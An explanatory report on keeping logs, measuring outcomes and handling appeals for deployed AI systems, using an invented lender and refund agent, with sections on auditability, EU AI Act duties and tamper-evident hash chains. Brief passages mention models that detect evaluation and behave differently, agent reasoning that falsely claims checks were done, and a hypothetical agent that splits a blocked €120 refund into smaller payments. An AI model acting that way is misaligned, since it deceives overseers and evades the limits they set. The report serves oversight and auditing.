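# Logging AI behaviour, measuring outcomes and contesting AI decisions

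## What records, outcomes and appeals can each show

Banks, insurers, employers and public offices use AI systems to decide who gets credit, insurance, an interview or a benefit. More and more firms also let AI systems make payments, send messages or change files on their behalf. An organisation that runs such a system needs a way to find out what it does and whether it does it well. It can keep records of what the system did, measure how the decisions turned out, and let the people affected challenge a decision and have it reviewed.

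Monitoring deployed AI systems is a young practice. The US standards body NIST held three workshops on the subject in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes best practices, validated methods and a common vocabulary as still at an early stage. Medicine is not obviously ahead. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

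### The people, the systems and the words

A *provider* develops an AI system or puts it on the market. A *deployer* uses it in its own operations, and one company can be both. An *affected person* is anyone the system makes decisions about or affects through its actions, whether or not they use it. Loan applicants, for example, usually don't use the bank's model themselves.

An *agent* is an AI system that acts by calling tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a payment service or a mailbox. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same definition. A *permission* is anything a system may do without a person's approval.

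A *log* is a record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. A *trace* is the linked log entries for one task or decision, in order, from request to result. A company can have logs without being able to link them into traces. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding product, Claude Code, but it cannot reliably link the separate requests that customers' software sends to its models, so it sees single tool calls from those customers and cannot reconstruct the longer sequences they belong to.

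An *outcome* is what happened in the world after the system produced its output. If the output is a letter refusing a loan, the outcome concerns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

*Contestation* is an affected person's challenge to a decision, seeking to have it reviewed, changed or remedied. Some authors use a broader definition, such as *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), which also allows challenges by human operators and third parties. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) considers only the layperson who received an unfavourable decision, and defines contestability as giving that person information on which to base a demand that the decision be revoked. Someone who contests a past decision, such as a refused loan, argues that it was wrong. This differs from what the technical literature calls *recourse*, where the person accepts the refusal as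 correct and asks what to change before applying again, perhaps by paying off a debt.

An *audit*, finally, is an examination of a system, and of the evidence about it, against stated criteria.

### Two running cases

Both cases are invented, and so are their numbers.

A lender uses a model to estimate the probability that each applicant for a consumer loan will repay it, and grants the loan if the estimate exceeds 0.90. Of 10,000 applications in a year, the lender grants 6,000 and refuses 4,000.

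An online shop uses a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds. The agent can pay up to €50 without approval, and anything larger goes to an employee. The shop gets 8,000 refund requests in a typical month. Of these, 6,500 are for €50 or less, and the agent pays 5,000 of them and declines 1,500. Another 1,200 are for between €50 and €200, and 300 are for more. The shop's owner is pleased with the agent and wants to raise its limit to €200.

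### What each kind of evidence reaches

A decision like the lender's can be right in two senses, which *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) illustrates mainly with lending. Let y be 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if not. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches y. The lender cannot yet observe y, so it works with a probability instead. Let x stand for the applicant's true features (income, debts, payment history), p(x) for the true chance that someone with those features repays, and τ for the lender's threshold, here 0.90. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it grants the loan exactly when p(x) is greater than τ. Such a decision can still turn out badly, because a sound borrower may lose her job.

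The actual decision is less reliable than one based on p itself, because the lender has only a model's estimate of p and applies it to the features on file, which may contain mistakes.

The log records this last layer. For a refused applicant, it might include the data as the model received them, the model's version, an estimate of 0.86, the threshold and the time. A reviewer can use it to confirm that the lender applied its own rule, and applied the same rule to the next applicant. It doesn't show whether this applicant would have repaid. Similarly, the shop's log shows that the agent read a message about a broken lamp, found the order and paid €45, but not whether the lamp was broken.

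A log may not even show whether a system kept to its rules. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant log entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied, however many events it holds. Suppose the shop logs the amount, time and recipient of every payment but not the approval. A €120 refund in that log could be a breach of the €50 limit or a refund that an employee approved.

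Outcomes provide some of the information missing from the log. Two years on, the lender finds that 300 of its 6,000 borrowers (5%) have defaulted. This is evidence of harm to the lender and probably to the borrowers, but it comes late, and by then the lender may well have replaced the model. Rao and colleagues list this problem among the main barriers to monitoring: the true answers needed to check a deployed system often arrive late, cost a lot or never appear. A single default also doesn't prove that the decision was an error, since it may have been justified by the evidence available at the time and the borrower unlucky.

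The more serious gap is that the lender has no repayment data on the 4,000 people it refused, because they never got a loan to repay. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, where the decision itself determines which cases have an outcome to measure. A model that turned away thousands of reliable applicants could still have a low default rate.

The shop learns its outcomes sooner, from inspecting returned goods and from payment disputes. Suppose these checks show that 100 of the month's 5,000 refunds went to people who weren't entitled to them. At an average of €30, that is a loss of €3,000, which the owner can accept. But the evidence covers only refunds up to €50, and the owner's question is about larger ones. Employees handled the 1,200 requests between €50 and €200, so the agent has no track record there. If those requests average €120 and the agent paid them all, it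 would pay out €144,000 a month without approval, on top of the present €150,000. People who cheat on refunds would also have a reason to ask for more once they noticed the new limit, so the 2% error rate on small refunds is a weak guide to the rate on larger ones.

Appeals bring in facts that the system never had. The file of the applicant with the estimate of 0.86 contains a court judgment against another person of the same name, one of the data errors that Freiesleben and colleagues mention. The log repeats the error, and no outcome will expose it, because she has no loan to repay. She is the person best placed to notice it, if someone shows her the file. With the judgment removed, the model might put her at 0.94, and the lender would then have to grant the loan under its own rule.

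An appeal can also add information that the file lacks. Another applicant may have a signed contract for a better job, but the model has no field for it. Freiesleben and colleagues call such material *overruling evidence*: further features that move the applicant across the lender's own threshold once the lender considers them. For the shop, it might be a photograph of the broken lamp sent to an address that the agent doesn't read.

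Appeals are limited as evidence because they come only from people who complain. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 refused applicants appeal and the lender reverses 60 of the refusals. The *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse in whole or in part, is then 30%. That rate can't be assumed to hold for all refusals, since people may appeal because they have a strong case, or because they have time and know how to write a letter. Even if the reviewers judged all 200 appeals correctly, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 60 to 3,860. Rao and colleagues report the same difficulty with user feedback in general. Workshop participants expected pop-up surveys to draw answers only from unhappy users, and according to earlier research, people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can.

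People also don't appeal against mistakes in their favour. A customer who received €40 she wasn't owed will keep quiet, and so will most borrowers when they get a loan they can't afford. Outcomes and appeals therefore show a lender nearly complementary kinds of mistake. Defaults can help identify loans it should not have granted, while successful appeals can help identify loans it was wrong to refuse.

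There is a case for appeals even if the deployer learns nothing from them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that accurate performance is not enough for people to accept a system's authority over them. They also need what he calls a credible second look, which combines a challenge they can bring in practice, an impartial review and a remedy that works. His main example is social media, where platforms gave far more people the means to publish and still faced a crisis over their right to set the rules. Abiri draws on political sociology and law and does not measure how refused borrowers feel, but if he is right, a lender with a very accurate model would still owe its applicants an appeal.

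### Why testing before release does not replace this evidence

All this comes after some people have already lost money or gone without a loan. It would be better to find faults in advance, and providers do test for them, but Rao and colleagues give several reasons why good results in a controlled setting may not carry over to real use. The same input can produce different outputs at different times. Real users behave in ways that testers don't anticipate. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

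Conditions also change after a system is tested. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point to incoming data drifting away from the training data, users adapting to the system's outputs, and unplanned uses. They add that a benchmark usually covers one model, whereas the deployed system includes data collection, other software and the people who act on the results.

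Anthropic has measured the human part in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. How much supervision an agent gets therefore depends partly on habits that users form over months, which testing the model alone would not have revealed. The data come from one company's product and mostly from software work, so the exact rates may not apply to a refund desk.

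The best defence of testing is that a developer can put a bound on the probability of meeting a type of failure the tests have missed. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an algorithm that certifies when this probability is small enough to stop testing. On a set of real coding-agent traces, it gave tighter bounds than a standard statistical estimate. This is better than stopping when the budget runs out, but some risk remains, and a bound from one stream of tasks holds for live use only as far as the live tasks resemble that stream. The shop's live tasks would stop resembling the tested ones as soon as customers learned of a €200 limit.

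The lender also had this gap in its outcome data before it released the model. The obvious way to test a new credit model is to run it on past applications, but the lender knows the repayment history only of people it lent to.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues separate three ideas that people often confuse. *Accountability* is the goal of being able to determine whether the system complied with the rules and who is responsible if it didn't. *Auditability* is the system's property of leaving enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to determine both. *Auditing* is the process of reconstructing what happened from that evidence, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

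If the shop has no record of approvals, even an excellent auditor with a month to work can't say whether an employee approved the €120 refund. The shop has audited a system that isn't auditable, so nobody can hold anyone to account. Nian and colleagues break auditability down into five conditions, which bear directly on what to record. Meeting them makes accountability possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a deployer can keep perfect records that nobody reads.

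An auditor also needs criteria, and settling them can be harder than getting the data. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positives, people rated likely to reoffend who did not, and argued that the tool's errors fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same rate of reoffending in each group. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same data because they defined fairness differently. An audit of the lender would lead to the same kind of dispute unless the parties agreed beforehand on what counts as unfair.

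### How the parts connect

A deployer needs to keep records from the start because it often can't recover them later. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about evaluation generally, noting that information about failures, operating conditions and how much a system was used may be unrecoverable unless someone collected it from the beginning. To learn anything from a default, the lender must be able to connect it to a particular decision, model version and set of data. A reviewer hearing an appeal needs the same records to tell whether the model was given the wrong court judgment.

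Deployers can use both outcomes and appeals to decide what a system may do without human approval. The shop's owner should check how the agent performs on refunds above €50, perhaps with an employee still approving each one, before letting it pay them alone. The lender might instead restrict its system by sending every refusal between 0.85 and 0.90 to a loan officer, if successful appeals cluster there. Any such change alters what the system does, and so what the deployer must record and measure.

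An auditor can check whether the log is complete, whether the deployer counted bad outcomes honestly, whether reviewers really reconsidered the appealed decisions, and whether the permissions followed from the results. A fault in an early step casts doubt on the later ones. If the shop's log is missing a tenth of its payments, the 2% error rate is in doubt, and so is any higher limit that the owner based on it.

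## Deciding what to record

Most software already writes logs, and engineers usually choose what to record with debugging in mind. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined the tool histories, test logs and progress records that agent projects produce. Many of these records help developers reproduce a failure but don't show who was answerable for it. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request justified the choice of recipient or which company policy allowed it. A travel-booking agent's log may record the booking call but not whether the traveller saw the final fare before paying.

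It is better for a deployer to work out what people will ask later, and record the facts that would answer each question, than to record everything. The shop's owner will want to know whether the agent stayed within its limit. A refused loan applicant will ask what was in her file, and two years later an analyst will ask which version of the model approved the loans that defaulted. A bigger log can still lack the fact in dispute, and it exposes customers' messages, passwords and the actions of staff to people who have no need to see them.

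### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues derive their five conditions of auditability from the verdict an auditor has to deliver. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding (comply or violate), r is whoever or whatever was responsible, and σ is the evidence's protection against alteration. Each element needs its own condition, and each condition has two measures.

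| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log; average share of the necessary fields present for each logged action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the log shows; number of steps, or amount of time, in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the log can decide; delay between a breach and the moment the log reveals it |
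| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Strength of protection on a four-step scale, from none to digitally signed; time needed to verify the whole record |

Suppose a log records when the shop's agent read a complaint and looked up an order. It also records the amount, time and recipient of every payment, but nothing about approvals. Employees approve 1,000 of the month's 1,500 larger requests, and the agent makes those payments too, bringing the total to 6,000 payments.

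The log contains all 6,000 payments, so action coverage is 1. If an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct a refund (amount, time, recipient and order number) and the payment entries lack the order number, field coverage is 0.75. A large refund goes through four phases (reading, lookup, approval and payment), and the log includes three of them, so phase coverage for that refund is also 0.75.

The shop has three rules that a computer could check: refunds over €50 need prior approval, no refund may exceed €500, and nobody may receive more than three refunds a month. Only the last two can be checked from the log, which gives 2/3, or 0.67. The chain of responsibility is complete for the 5,000 small refunds but broken for the 1,000 that an employee approved, which gives 5,000/6,000, or 0.83.

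The log doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the rule that matters most to the owner was followed, even though these scores look respectable. Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable if it meets a minimum value for every measure, but they leave each deployer to set those values and give no guidance on what they should be. The shop would probably learn more by listing its rules and checking, for each one, whether the log shows if it was followed, because a share of 0.67 doesn't identify the rule that can't be checked.

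The conditions also depend on one another. Nobody can check a rule against actions or phases that the log leaves out, and if someone could have altered the record unnoticed, the other four scores are of little use. The integrity scale therefore rises from append-only storage to hash chains, which link the entries so that later changes can be detected, and then to signatures.

Nian and colleagues argue that each of the five conditions can fail while the others hold, and that other candidates either reduce to one of the five or, like privacy, limit how a deployer may collect evidence. They don't claim a formal proof that the list is complete, and they allow that robots, for example, might need something more. The general aim of auditability has wider support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include it among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a document that drew on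 more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

To state the undecidability result formally, let π be a rule that a computer can check, F the fields needed to check it, and S the steps of the run whose records could bear on it. For the shop's approval rule, S includes both the approval step and the payment. If some field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, then π evaluates to ⊥ (undecidable).

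The two-line proof is that deciding π requires every field in F, and all the relevant records combined lack one of those fields, so no one can decide π from them. Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep, but it is useful in practice because whoever designs the log determines, in doing so, which rules anyone can check later.

Here are five refunds under the rule that anything over €50 needs prior approval.

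| Refund | Amount | Paid at | What the log holds on approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €45 | 10:02 | Nothing | Comply |
| B | €120 | 11:30 | Employee 14 approved €120 for refund B at 11:21 | Comply |
| C | €120 | 13:05 | Employee 14 approved €120 for refund C at 13:40 | Violate |
| D | €180 | 14:10 | Employee 9 declined refund D at 14:02 | Violate |
| E | €90 | 15:15 | Nothing; staff could also approve by telephone, which the log did not capture | Undecidable |

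Refund C is a breach because the approval came 35 minutes after the money had gone, which can be seen only by comparing the two times. Refund E is harder to judge because the blank has two possible meanings. If the log captured every approval, the blank would prove that nobody had approved the refund, and the verdict would be "violate". But the log leaves out telephone approvals, so the blank doesn't show whether anyone approved it. Nian and colleagues describe the general form of this problem. Their measure of phase coverage can't by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for entering and leaving a phase, but treat the problem as open.

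The log has no approval for refund A either, but the amount is enough to decide the case, since a €45 refund complies with or without approval. Read literally, with approval among the fields the rule needs, the proposition would make A undecidable. It is more sensible to let F depend on the case, so that it always includes the amount but includes the approval only when the amount is above €50.

To decide cases like E, the shop needs these fields:

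- the refund's own number and the order number, on the approval entry as well as the payment entry;
- the amount requested, the amount approved and the amount paid;
- the limit in force at the time, because the owner may raise it to €200 next month;
- the state of the approval, which is "not needed", "requested", "granted", "declined" or "expired", so that a blank never has to stand for any of them;
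- the approver's identity, and whether that person had authority to approve the amount;
- the times of the request, the answer and the payment, all from one clock.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a similar list from OWASP, a non-profit that writes software security standards. OWASP requires audit logs to record the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision. This covers most of what the shop needs, but not the limit in force.

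The proposition is about what the log alone can establish. An auditor could also ask the employee about refund E, and might get a reliable answer the next day, but probably not six months and several thousand refunds later. Some techniques can reconstruct part of a lost record. Nian and colleagues tested one that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text units correctly, but only 22–24% in a harder test with every agent identifier stripped out. Signals of this kind also cannot recover an approval that was never logged.

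The scheme is also limited to rules a computer can check, which excludes "Refund only goods that arrived damaged". Refund B satisfies the approval rule even if the customer broke the lamp herself.

### Fields for a loan decision

The lender's model takes no actions, so its record can be shorter:

- an application number that follows the case into the repayment data and any appeal;
- the inputs as the model received them, each with its source and date;
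- the version of the model, and of the software that prepares the data for it;
- the score and the threshold in force that day;
- the main reasons for the score, with the method that produced them;
- any human edit, with the old value, the new value, the person, the time and the ground for it.

The source of each input matters for the applicant with the estimate of 0.86, whose file contains somebody else's court judgment. An entry reading "court judgment: yes" would confirm what the model received. If the entry also includes the name of the register and shows that the judgment was matched to the applicant by name alone, a reviewer can see how the mistake happened and look for other applicants with the same problem.

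The lender should store the reasons for a refusal at the time of the decision, since a later model or a different explanation method may produce other reasons for it, and the applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. A reviewer should still trust the inputs and the score more than the reasons, which are a summary generated by software. The lender can test the inputs and the score by running the stored version of the model on the stored inputs. If it doesn't get 0.86 again, something is missing from the record.

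Human edits are easy to overlook. Suppose a loan officer changes an applicant's monthly income from €2,400 to €2,900, and her score rises from 0.88 to 0.91. If the log contains only the final figures, this looks like an ordinary approval by the model. If the applicant defaults, an analyst will count the default against the model, even though the officer's edit may have led to the mistaken approval. Without a recorded reason for the edit, the analyst also can't tell whether the officer was correcting an error or doing the applicant a favour.

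### What human reviewers add to the record

Many deployers put a person between the model and the decision, and the log often reduces that person's part to a tick in a box. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this loses much of what matters. In its account, many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and the system, such as confusion over who was supposed to decide, and a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors doesn't capture them. The paper calls this the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum set of things to record:

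- transfers of authority between the person and the system;
- the role the system was supposed to have, and the role it had in practice;
- the points at which a person exercised oversight;
- episodes in which someone noticed a misunderstanding and repaired it;
- signs that the parties had a shared understanding in the first place;
- who owned the final decision.

The difference between the model's supposed role and its real one is probably the most useful of these for the lender. Suppose the lender sends refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.90 to a loan officer, and its policy describes the model as advice. Over a year the officer sees 600 such cases, confirms the refusal in 594 and has each file open for a median of 20 seconds. Each case carries the entry "human review: yes". But the officer rarely disagreed with the model and had the files open only briefly, which suggests that the model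 was making the decisions. This isn't proof, since the model may have been right 594 times and a practised officer can read a simple file quickly, but it gives the lender a reason to have a second officer review a sample without seeing the score.

The paper argues for the schema on the basis of what the law should mean in practice. It illustrates the argument with an invented hiring process and one real dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its website chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. These two examples can show that such failures occur, but not how common they are or whether richer records would reduce them.

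Even the simplest of these fields, the name of the person who checked the result, may be hard to add. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing calls to language models, partly to meet the EU's logging rules. The tool helped developers trace errors that customers reported, but it recorded usage by client organisation, so its logs didn't show which individual had checked a result. Recording individual users would have required changing how they sign in and might have conflicted with data privacy.

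### What an agent's recorded reasoning proves

Many agents work through a task in writing before they act. A deployer can store this text, which reads like an explanation. Suppose the trace of the €45 refund for the lamp contains the sentence "I have checked the order, and the customer is within the return period." This entry proves only that the model produced the sentence. To prove that the agent looked up the order, the deployer needs a separate entry with the request to the order system and the data it returned.

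*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes such an account as "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". The paper studies oversight in which one language model checks another, and notes that a confident list of completed checks might lead the overseer to treat the audit as finished and approve a flawed result. A human reviewer could make the same mistake.

Reasoning text can still tell an investigator where to look, though some of it is stronger evidence than the rest. An agent may well write that it did a check whether or not it did, so that statement is weak evidence. If the trace instead contains "the customer is not entitled to this, but a refund will end the conversation", that is much harder to explain unless something went wrong. The absence of such a sentence proves little, since the agent may have acted for the same reason without writing it down. *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*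 (OpenAI, 2026) reported reduced monitorability for that model, so a deployer shouldn't assume that recorded reasoning will be equally informative across models.

The shop should store the model's reasoning next to the tool calls, mark it as the model's own account, and not rely on it to enforce any rule. For example, the rule "The agent must look up the order before paying" is useful only if compliance is checked against the order system's entries rather than the agent's own statement.

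### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their use (Annex III), and others because they are part of a regulated product (Annex I). According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting the deployer's monitoring in use.

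The article gives a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, so it gives none for a loan model. The biometric logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them within the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers. Six months is far less than the two years the lender waits to learn about defaults. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is developing a tool for signing logs, points out that Article 12 does not require logs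 to be tamper-proof.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and set 2 August 2028 as the new start for Annex I systems. One reason the legislators gave was that technical standards were late. The law doesn't change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for certain products whose own safety rules protect people equally well.

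The Act applies to a system already in use before the relevant start date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses that now have the December 2027 date, so the lender should plan for it. If the lender built the model itself, it has the duties of both provider and deployer. It may avoid them for a while if it leaves the model unchanged, though few lenders would want to keep the same credit model for long.

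The shop's refund agent is probably outside the high-risk category, because paying refunds isn't among the uses Annex III covers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that even a system in one of the listed fields isn't automatically high-risk. The owner therefore has mostly her own reasons for keeping good records, since she wants to know where the money went.

A deployer can also meet the logging duty and still be unable to supervise its system. *Agentic process evidence* stresses that Article 14 makes human oversight a separate duty from logging. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the letter of Article 12 yet fail to support oversight if its entries don't make clear what kind of event each one describes and how the events relate. For example, an entry reading "employee 14, refund B, 11:21" doesn't show whether the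 employee approved the refund or only looked at it.

### Standards in preparation

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging for AI systems, has circulated as a draft. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply, but only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Until then, a draft is useful guidance but gives no legal protection.

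Engineers have also submitted proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. These are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit, and the IETF has not adopted them as standards. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) specifies verifiable records of agents' conversations, so that an operator can later compare what an agent did with what it was supposed to do. A proposal by Sato defines audit records for whole sessions, alerts and event logs, and includes a mapping to Article 12.

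A later version of Sato's proposal, again only an IETF draft, has two fields that would help the shop. One links each event to the event that caused it, which would tie a payment to its approval. The other numbers the events in a session, so a gap can show that an entry is missing. Neither field would reveal a telephone approval that was never logged.

### How well existing agents do

Direct evidence on the logs of deployed agents is scarce, but Nian and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with a tool that inspects program code without running it. The tool reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them (44%) critical. In 64% of the findings, a function that acts on the outside world accepted input from the language model without checking it.

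The paper connects this to logging by treating security as a precondition of auditability. If an attacker can make a tool run arbitrary commands, the record of what the tool did is no longer trustworthy. That is reasonable, but none of the 617 findings counts missing log fields, and a project could keep detailed logs or none at all, however secure its code is.

The count may also include false alarms, so it is hard to accept Nian and colleagues' description of the six-project scan as a lower bound on the problem. Only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on another project, the AI assistant OpenClaw, it produced 680 raw findings. Automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers. The researchers acknowledge that the tool is their own, that the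 evidence is indirect and that they examined no commercial systems.

A deployer can get a better answer about its own agent by asking the provider. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" with six questions. Five correspond to the conditions, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing or have become separated from the actions they describe. The shop's owner could also try to determine from last month's log whether 50 refunds above €50 followed the approval rule.

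### Whether ordinary monitoring or blocking would be enough

Engineers may already have some of this in their observability tools, which show a running system's prompts, tool calls, errors and costs on a dashboard. Nian and colleagues argue that such tools don't address responsibility or integrity, and that a dashboard without approvals or callers' identities can't support a verdict. Their evidence on this point is thin, since the comparison rests on one 2024 survey of 17 tools. The company that installed Langfuse is a fairer example. Its tool did most of what the company wanted but fell short on one field, the individual reviewer. The shop may well be in the same position, and could keep its dashboard and add the approval fields to it.

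The other objection is that preventing a bad payment is better than documenting it. If the payment service rejects any refund above €50 without an approval code, no breach can occur, and there seems to be nothing to record. This argument is strong when the shop can't get the money back, and an owner who can do only one should choose the block.

Suppose an agent tries to pay a customer €120, the service blocks the payment for exceeding the limit, and the agent then pays the same customer €50, €50 and €20. Each of these payments is within the limit, so someone who sees only successful payments would have to notice that the three belong together. A record of the blocked attempt makes the workaround plain. The owner also needs records to find out whether the block was active on a given day and how many honest customers it turned away.

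The two measures use mostly the same software, so a deployer may not have to choose between them. Software that pauses an action for checking already has the action's details, the rule and the decision, so it can record all three. Nian and colleagues report tests of such a system, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds while writing signed records.

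Aegis is also the researchers' own system, and a prepared set of attacks is easier to handle than an inventive customer, so the perfect score doesn't predict how well it would work at the refund desk. The delay is more likely to be similar there, and it is tiny compared with the seconds a language model takes to answer. The records' one weakness was that they identified the component that carried out each action but not the full chain of people and agents that led to it, so a shop whose agents pass work to each other would have to build that tracking itself.

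## Keeping records intact, private and available

Even a log that includes every approval is weak evidence if someone could have edited it afterwards. Suppose the shop's agent pays a €120 refund without approval, and the engineer who set up the agent later changes the entry to €50, which is within the agent's limit. In an ordinary database, the new figure replaces the old one, so an auditor reading the table can't tell that the entry was changed.

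It is hard to stop someone with full access to a computer from changing the files on it. A *tamper-evident record* is meant only to make such changes detectable.

### How a hash chain works

The main tool is a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and a small change to the text gives a different code. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, produces a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

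*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, describes the procedure for agents' logs. The recorder writes each entry in a standard form, so that a stray space or a different order of fields can't affect the hash. It stores the previous entry's hash in the new entry and then hashes the whole new entry, so each hash depends on every entry before it.

You can check a toy version on a calculator. To get an entry's hash, we multiply the previous hash by 31, add the refund in euros and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from an arbitrary 123.

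| Entry | Refund | Previous hash, stored in the entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €45 | 123 | 858 |
| 2 | €120 | 858 | 718 |
| 3 | €30 | 718 | 288 |

Now the engineer changes the second refund to €50. The hash of that entry becomes 648 (31 × 858 + 50 = 26,648), but the third entry still contains 718, so anyone who checks the chain will find the break. The engineer could hide it by writing 648 into the third entry. That changes the third entry's own hash from 288 to 118, so the engineer would also have to update a fourth entry and every entry after it.

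A computer can recompute the hashes quickly, so an engineer with enough access can rebuild the whole chain. Signatures make this harder. The recorder signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. The engineer can't produce new signatures without the private key, but the shop's owner can, because the key belongs to the shop.

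To guard against tampering by the owner as well, the shop can, for example, send the latest hash, here 288, to an outside timestamping service each evening. The service returns a signed confirmation of the hash and the time. If someone later rewrites the log, the hash at that point in the log will be 118, which won't match the confirmation. The service receives only the hash, so it gets no information about the customers.

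*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry held its hash. Sealing the events in batches of 100, each with its own hash, closed this gap. Neither measure revealed a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Comparing the log with hashes deposited externally revealed all ten forks.

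Their system stores its hashes on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be better for parties who have already agreed on an auditor. The blockchain is meant for disputing organisations that never agreed on a neutral party, so the shop probably doesn't need a blockchain.

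### Levels of protection and their cost

The integrity scale in *Auditable Agents* has four levels.

| Level | Protection | What could still happen at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nobody can check for changes | The engineer changes any amount unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes bind their contents | The engineer may be able to change an amount within an entry |
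| 2: hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it | The engineer rebuilds the rest of the chain |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can check the entries without relying on the original system | Whoever holds the key rebuilds the chain and signs it again |

Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. Their scale has no separate level for logs whose hashes are deposited with an outside party, so a log that its owner could rewrite may still reach the top level. A deployer that reports level 3 should therefore also report where it deposits its hashes and how often.

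The protection adds little delay. Nian and colleagues' own recorder, Aegis, reaches level 3 and adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Only one call in twenty was delayed by more than 14.7 milliseconds. These figures include the check against the rules and a round trip to the checking service. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, which does no such checks, took a median of about 48 microseconds per event. If a refund at the shop involves four tool calls, Aegis would add roughly 33 milliseconds, which no customer would notice.

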